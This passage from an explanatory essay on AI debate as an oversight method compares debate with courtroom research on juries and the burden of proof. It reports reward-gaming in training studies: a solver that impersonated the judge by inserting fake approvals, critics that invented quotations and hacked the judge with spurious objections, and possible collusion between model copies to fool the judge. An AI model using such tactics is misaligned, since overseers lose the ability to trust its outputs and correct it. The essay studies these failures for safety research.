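Carro and colleagues describe several other limitations. The questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they required long reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. Some of the AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters. The researchers told judges to keep to their assigned belief but also to revise it for good reasons, which may have seemed contradictory. They tried only two panel sizes and didn't test voting among a mix of models. The debaters had to defend whichever statement they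 were given, so the results don't show how well a panel would perform against a debater that could search for the falsehood most likely to fool the panel.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Different models on a panel make many of the same mistakes, as copies of one model could be expected to. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

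Kohli calculated how strongly the judges' errors went together, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that judges always go wrong on the same items. The average correlation between two judges was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

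The panel was right on 72% of the items, whereas a panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on three other sets of questions the best single model beat the panel. Relying on the best model alone requires knowing beforehand which one it is.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about one item in 5,000.

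Choosing models from different companies helped little. The two most correlated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Kohli's main test is open to objection because the "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a test of which of two responses is better, where the answers were fixed in advance. By a rough estimate, ten human judges would have provided between four and six effective votes. People may therefore make better panels than models do, although they cost more.

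Other measurements from 2026 also show correlated errors, but some support a different conclusion about the value of a panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping, and found that the 21 combinations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. Errors were more alike within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34). Yet the panel did better than any of its members, so a panel can help even when it amounts to only two or three effective votes.

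Asking one model repeatedly adds very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from Qwen3 models on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46% to 48%. Repeated votes can still give a smoother reward, as in the Google DeepMind example where one judge votes eight times, but those votes are not eight independent opinions.

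In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested panels of small models that checked students' answers against an answer key. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. Letting judges criticise each other's verdicts lowered accuracy in every set-up tested. Judges who had been right sometimes switched to another judge's confident mistake, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gave the panel little to discuss. A debate judge has no answer key, so a panel may have more to discuss but also more room for error.

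None of these studies measured the correlation while a debater was trying to mislead the panel. A falsehood that appeals to one model may well appeal to the others, so a panel that seems fairly diverse on ordinary questions could be less diverse in a debate. Researchers could test this by measuring the correlation separately on debates where the false side argues unusually well.

### What the burden of proof does

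Judges may still be unsure after debate, deliberation and a vote. Courts deal with this through the burden of proof. The party that bears the burden loses if the fact-finder remains in doubt, and a standard of proof determines how much doubt is too much. In most civil cases, the party suing only has to show that its claim is more likely than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Cicchini (2016) traces that phrase to 1798 and notes that the US Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Constitution requires this standard.

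A stricter standard of proof, like the scepticism described earlier, leads the judge to accept fewer false claims and reject more true ones, but it does not make the judge better at telling them apart.

Jurors may not apply a standard of proof as the law intends. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, gave mock jurors one of three standards, expressed either in legal language or as a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. When the standards were numbers, jurors found for the plaintiff less often as the standard became stricter. The legal definitions did not have this effect. MacCoun and Kerr's groups did respond to a verbal standard, perhaps because jurors who wanted to acquit could use its wording as an argument during deliberation.

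The meaning of a verbal standard may also depend on the case. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) suggest that how serious an offence is could change what jurors understand by reasonable doubt. In most of the research they cite, a more serious offence either made no difference or made jurors more inclined to acquit.

This is an argument for separating the judge's opinion from the decision in AI debate. The judge could give a probability that a claim is true, and software could compare it with a threshold that the judge never sees. The judge wouldn't have to interpret a phrase like "reasonable doubt", and researchers could check the accuracy of the probabilities on questions with known answers.

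### Requiring 90% confidence before accepting a risky claim

The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a software update is safe to install. Installing a harmful update leads to nine days of repairs, and refusing a safe one delays work by a day. If the judge thinks the update is safe with probability p, installing it loses 9 × (1 − p) days on average and refusing it loses p days. The two are equal when p is 0.9, so the judge should require at least 90% confidence that the update is safe.

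The following invented results for 100 safe and 100 harmful updates show what that requirement achieves:

| Judge's confidence that the update is safe | Safe updates | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 30 | 3 |
| 50% to 90% | 45 | 27 |
| Below 50% | 25 | 70 |

With a threshold of 50%, the judge approves 30 harmful updates and refuses 25 safe ones. These 55 mistakes lead to a loss of 295 days. With a threshold of 90%, the judge approves only 3 harmful updates but refuses 70 safe ones. The judge then makes more mistakes, 73 in total, but they lead to a loss of only 97 days.

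The calculation works only if judges who state 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time. If a judge who states 90% has only a 75% chance of being right, installing the update loses 2.25 days on average and refusing it loses 0.75, so the judge should refuse. Researchers would need to convert stated confidence into the accuracy that past judges achieved at that level, using debates in which the false side argued well. Otherwise a persuasive debater could push a judge's confidence over the threshold even when the claim is no more likely to be true.

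Requiring a unanimous panel is another way to set a high standard, but it has the same weakness. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are right 77% of the time. But when a misleading argument lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, 77% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Kohli's nine models, which nobody was trying to deceive, were right in 91% of their unanimous answers, barely enough for the software update.

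A high threshold also makes the two debaters' tasks unequal. The debater arguing that the update is safe has to leave almost no doubt, while the opponent only has to raise some. That helps both an honest opponent who has found a real flaw and a dishonest one who can only make the update sound risky. Since opposing experts often make mock jurors doubt sound and flawed research alike, a high threshold could block many safe updates.

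The threshold is useful when there is a safe, easy option in the meantime, such as keeping the old software. If the question is whether to give a patient an urgent treatment, refusing may be as dangerous as going ahead. When the two mistakes are about equally harmful, the best threshold is close to 50%, and a cautious burden of proof offers little protection against a judge who has believed the wrong side.

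## What changes when debaters are trained to win over the judge

The Las Vegas public defenders in Abrams and Yoon's study averaged fewer than eight trials each over three years. If a tactic raised the chance of winning a trial from 50% to 55%, a lawyer would have to compare about 1,600 trials with the tactic and 1,600 without it to detect the difference reliably. Lawyers share advice, but they can't test it on that scale.

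A model in training can practise against the same judge thousands of times. Even a small university experiment, described below, used about 15,000 pairs of speeches, all scored with the help of the same fixed judge. Courtroom findings therefore carry over unevenly to AI debate. If mock jurors fall for something that no lawyer has practised on them, a trained debater will probably exploit it more. Jurors' resistance to ordinary lawyers is much weaker evidence that they would resist a debater with thousands of attempts behind it.

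### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Average-case reliability is how often a judge is right on a normal range of questions. Worst-case reliability is how often the judge is right on questions an opponent would choose. If a judge errs on 2% of questions, a court with that judge would get about 2% of its cases wrong, because lawyers have to argue the case they are given and don't know which questions the judge gets wrong.

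A debater defending a false answer often has many lines of argument, each leading to a different final question for the judge. Suppose each line has an independent 2% chance of ending in a question the judge gets wrong, and the debater has learned to recognise those questions.

| Lines of argument available | Chance that at least one leads to a wrong ruling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
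| 200 | 98% |

The judge is as good as before, but the false side can now win almost every time. The table assumes that the opponent can't move the dispute to a different point. In the prime-counting example, Bob limited Alice's control over the judge's final question by choosing which count to challenge.

Training can find such errors without anybody intending it. Suppose a debater wins 30% of the time with ordinary falsehoods and 90% with one that exploits an error by the judge, but uses the second kind in only 1% of debates. If each round of training makes a tactic more common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of using the successful one triple every round. After five rounds, the debater uses it in 71% of debates, and after seven, in 96%. (These figures are invented.)

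### Training debaters on stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan had found no significant improvement. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, and used the same kind of hidden story as Michael and Khan's experiments. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

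On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants to persuade the judge made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

Debaters and consultants also learned different habits in training. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Consultants seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the original judge with GPT-4o, the debaters who had done best with the original judge also did best with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one judge.

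However, the opponent's replies seem to have contributed little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who argued opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Judges were equally accurate after single-round debates, in which nobody could reply. They apparently benefited from seeing evidence for both answers, but not much from refutation, which the original argument for debate depends on.

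### Training against a fixed AI judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind later ran a more demanding experiment, in which they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics without using the known answers. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself.

The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's ratings alone, without a critic. They also trained a model directly on the correct answers to estimate the best achievable result.

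| Training reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating of the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain is small, but debate's stability later in training matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, even as the model's rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to fool the judge. This stability makes debate much safer where nobody knows the right answers, since nobody can then tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

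The model trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge. It inserted comments into its solutions as though the judge had already approved them, and by 30% of the way through training it did this or something similar about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A lawyer could not impersonate a jury this way, so the courtroom research gave no reason to expect this failure.

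Kenton's team suspects that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit that source's flaws unless something prevents it. A critic can prevent this, but it is also rewarded for fooling the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

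Even with limits, the critic rarely conceded by late in training. Kenton and colleagues had told it in some runs to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. It complained about ambiguous wording, and when allowed more words it used bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words, the critic invented quotations. Allowing the solver a rebuttal then made the judge more reliable, but the solver also began to write in capitals.

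This would be intolerable in a court, where each wrong verdict harms someone. It matters less in training, because users will see only the solver's first answer. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. False criticisms do limited damage if correct solutions still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. If the critic can discredit both equally well, training no longer rewards the solver for being right.

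The researchers also trained a critic with the correct answers, rewarding it for leading the judge to the true verdict. This critic had to support right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It improved slowly, although another version learned to classify the solutions accurately, so knowing which solutions were right was not enough to persuade this judge.

Kenton and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues that had a less favourable result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. The Google DeepMind team points out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems at the start. That may explain the difference, but there are only two experiments and they differ in several ways, so it is too early to say which result is typical. Both used mathematics,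 where it should be easier to tell a sound criticism from a merely persuasive one than in, say, policy research.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The obfuscated arguments problem could lead even a judge who never errs to accept a falsehood. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that the problem arose in their physics debates even after they introduced cross-examination.

Their simplest illustration is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and nobody has published a fast general method for finding them. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. He picks one at random, Alice divides that range in two, and they repeat the process. The dispute will almost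 certainly end with a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will correctly rule for Alice on that range.

In the earlier dispute about counting primes, Bob could work out which figure was false. Here he would have to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, since Bob could explain why testing for primes is easier than factoring. Their physics examples are harder to dismiss. In these, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and repeats the process. The result looks like an honest argument, and even the debater doesn't know where the errors are. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument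 for every physics question they had been using.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the debaters have time to check 20. They will find the error 2% of the time. In the other 98% of debates, the judge sees no error in the steps checked, while one side insists that there must be one somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if a dishonest critic attacked a sound argument. Rejecting both arguments to keep falsehoods from winning would therefore also stop honest debaters from using complicated arguments.

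Lawyers sometimes suspect that an expert report is wrong but can't find the flaw. Hiring a better expert may help. A debater facing a copy of itself doesn't have that option, because the copy can't find the flaw either.

### Allowing for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Systematic human error is a weak point in the safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues. Irving, a co-author, proposed a partial remedy in 2025. The remedy assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, though nobody knows which ones.

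Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose up to 1% of all questions and dictate the judge's answers to them. Alice wins only if her argument still succeeds with those answers. Bob could have chosen the questions that people get wrong, so a winning argument can't depend on those errors. To enforce the limit, researchers save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it which questions it would override. They also test the copy on a sample of ordinary questions to check that it overrides no more than 1%. Cross-examination in AI debate uses saved copies in a similar way.

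It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a percentage of. If people normally encounter a million questions, Bob may override 10,000. If only 200 of the million bear on the dispute, he can override them all and defeat even a true claim. One reader of the proposal raised a similar objection.

Researchers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters ask the judge. Bob could then override two of the 200. But this assumes that the judge is wrong on at most 1% of the questions debaters have learned to ask, and judge hacking is the main reason to doubt that. The error rate is also hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion is to raise Bob's allowance until debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. That keeps debate practical but doesn't establish how often the judge is wrong.

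Irving's guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't by itself deal with flaws that Bob can't find.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick one and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

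Suppose Alice offers four smaller claims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks a claim, says that 75% is too low, and the judge rules on that claim. She gains 0.25 points (100% minus 75%) if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false.

- When one unknown claim is false, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, which averages zero.
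- When all four claims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.25 every time.

Alice therefore gains from a sound argument but not from an obfuscated one, even though Bob never finds the flaw in the obfuscated one. In the full version, she breaks the chosen claim down again, and the rewards grow with each round until the judge can rule on a claim directly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computation comparable to Alice's, provided each claim has only a few parts. Their bound on his computation grows roughly eightfold with each additional part. Honest Alice also has to know whether her smaller claims are true, and her argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

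For example, suppose each part of an argument has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten parts, it could be wrong up to 50% of the time. If it only needs a majority of 99 papers and 66 support it, the figure is about 20%. The protocol may reject a correct argument of the first kind, in which case Alice must find a more robust one. (The theorem in an earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

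The protection against dishonest arguments holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still win on particular ones, as she does three times in four in the example. Li and colleagues later obtained a guarantee for each question, using the earlier rule that lets Bob reject fragile arguments. Under their rules, honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, which should make training more stable.

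The guarantee depends on repeating the debate many times. In the example of the 99 papers, Bob had about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking a paper at random. If each paper's reliability depended on 99 further claims of the same kind, and each of those on another 99, his chance would fall to 1 in 64. Running the debate about 190 times would give him a 95% chance of reaching an error, while checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims.

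Both protocols assume that the judge's final rulings are correct. They address flaws that debaters can't find, while Irving's proposal addresses the judge's errors. A real debate could easily have both problems. UK AISI still lists testing prover–estimator debate with human participants as open work. People are often poor at stating probabilities, so human debaters might struggle with Bob's task for reasons that wouldn't apply to a trained model.

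### Persuasion without an opponent

Courtroom research is about persuasion by people, and AI systems are now more persuasive than people, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first study, people rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues and could win cash prizes.

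The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters. In a later study, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have said. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance. In another study, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

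These results don't show that AI debate would fail. Each participant heard from only one persuader, as in consultancy, whereas in a debate the honest side would be just as skilled at persuasion. The policy questions also had no known correct answer, and the researchers measured changes in agreement, not accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

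If refuting one of those claims takes three times as many words as making it, an opponent with the same word limit can answer only a third of them. Debates that follow a single disputed claim should reduce this advantage, provided the judge doesn't still believe the claims the opponent had no room to answer.

### What researchers can do with debaters but not with lawyers

Debaters can train on many verdicts, which makes them more dangerous than lawyers but also much easier to study. A court can't repeat a trial with the lawyers on opposite sides. When Arnesen and colleagues compared debaters, they had them swap sides on every question so that a debater wouldn't seem better just because it had the easier side. Kenton and colleagues set saved versions of the solver against earlier and later versions of the critic to see whether each was still improving or only adapting to the other.

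To help detect judge hacking, researchers can also give a debater's speeches to a judge it has never encountered, as Arnesen's team did. If the debater's success largely disappears, it has probably learned the original judge's quirks. Success with both judges is less informative, because the research on panels found that different models make many of the same mistakes.

Questions with known answers are more informative. Google DeepMind's researchers could see accuracy falling while rewards rose only because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. A random sample of such questions, however, mainly measures how reliable the judge is on average. If a judge makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen debates, the error rate on that kind of question is probably below 1%, but a trained debater may avoid that kind of question.

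Researchers could look for the worst case by training a debater only to defend answers they know to be false, and letting it practise against the judge and an honest opponent for as long as the real debaters will. They could then report how often it wins, both overall and on the tenth of questions where it does best. If it won often, they could use those debates to find errors to fix before anyone relied on the judge. A low win rate would be less conclusive, because a more capable model might find errors that this one missed.

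Such tests also assume that the debaters are trying to beat each other. If a model already had aims of its own, two copies might cooperate to fool the judge. The Google DeepMind team therefore proposes starting debate training before models are inclined to do this. A bad habit in a trained model is also present in every copy, whereas a lawyer's misleading habit affects that lawyer's own cases.
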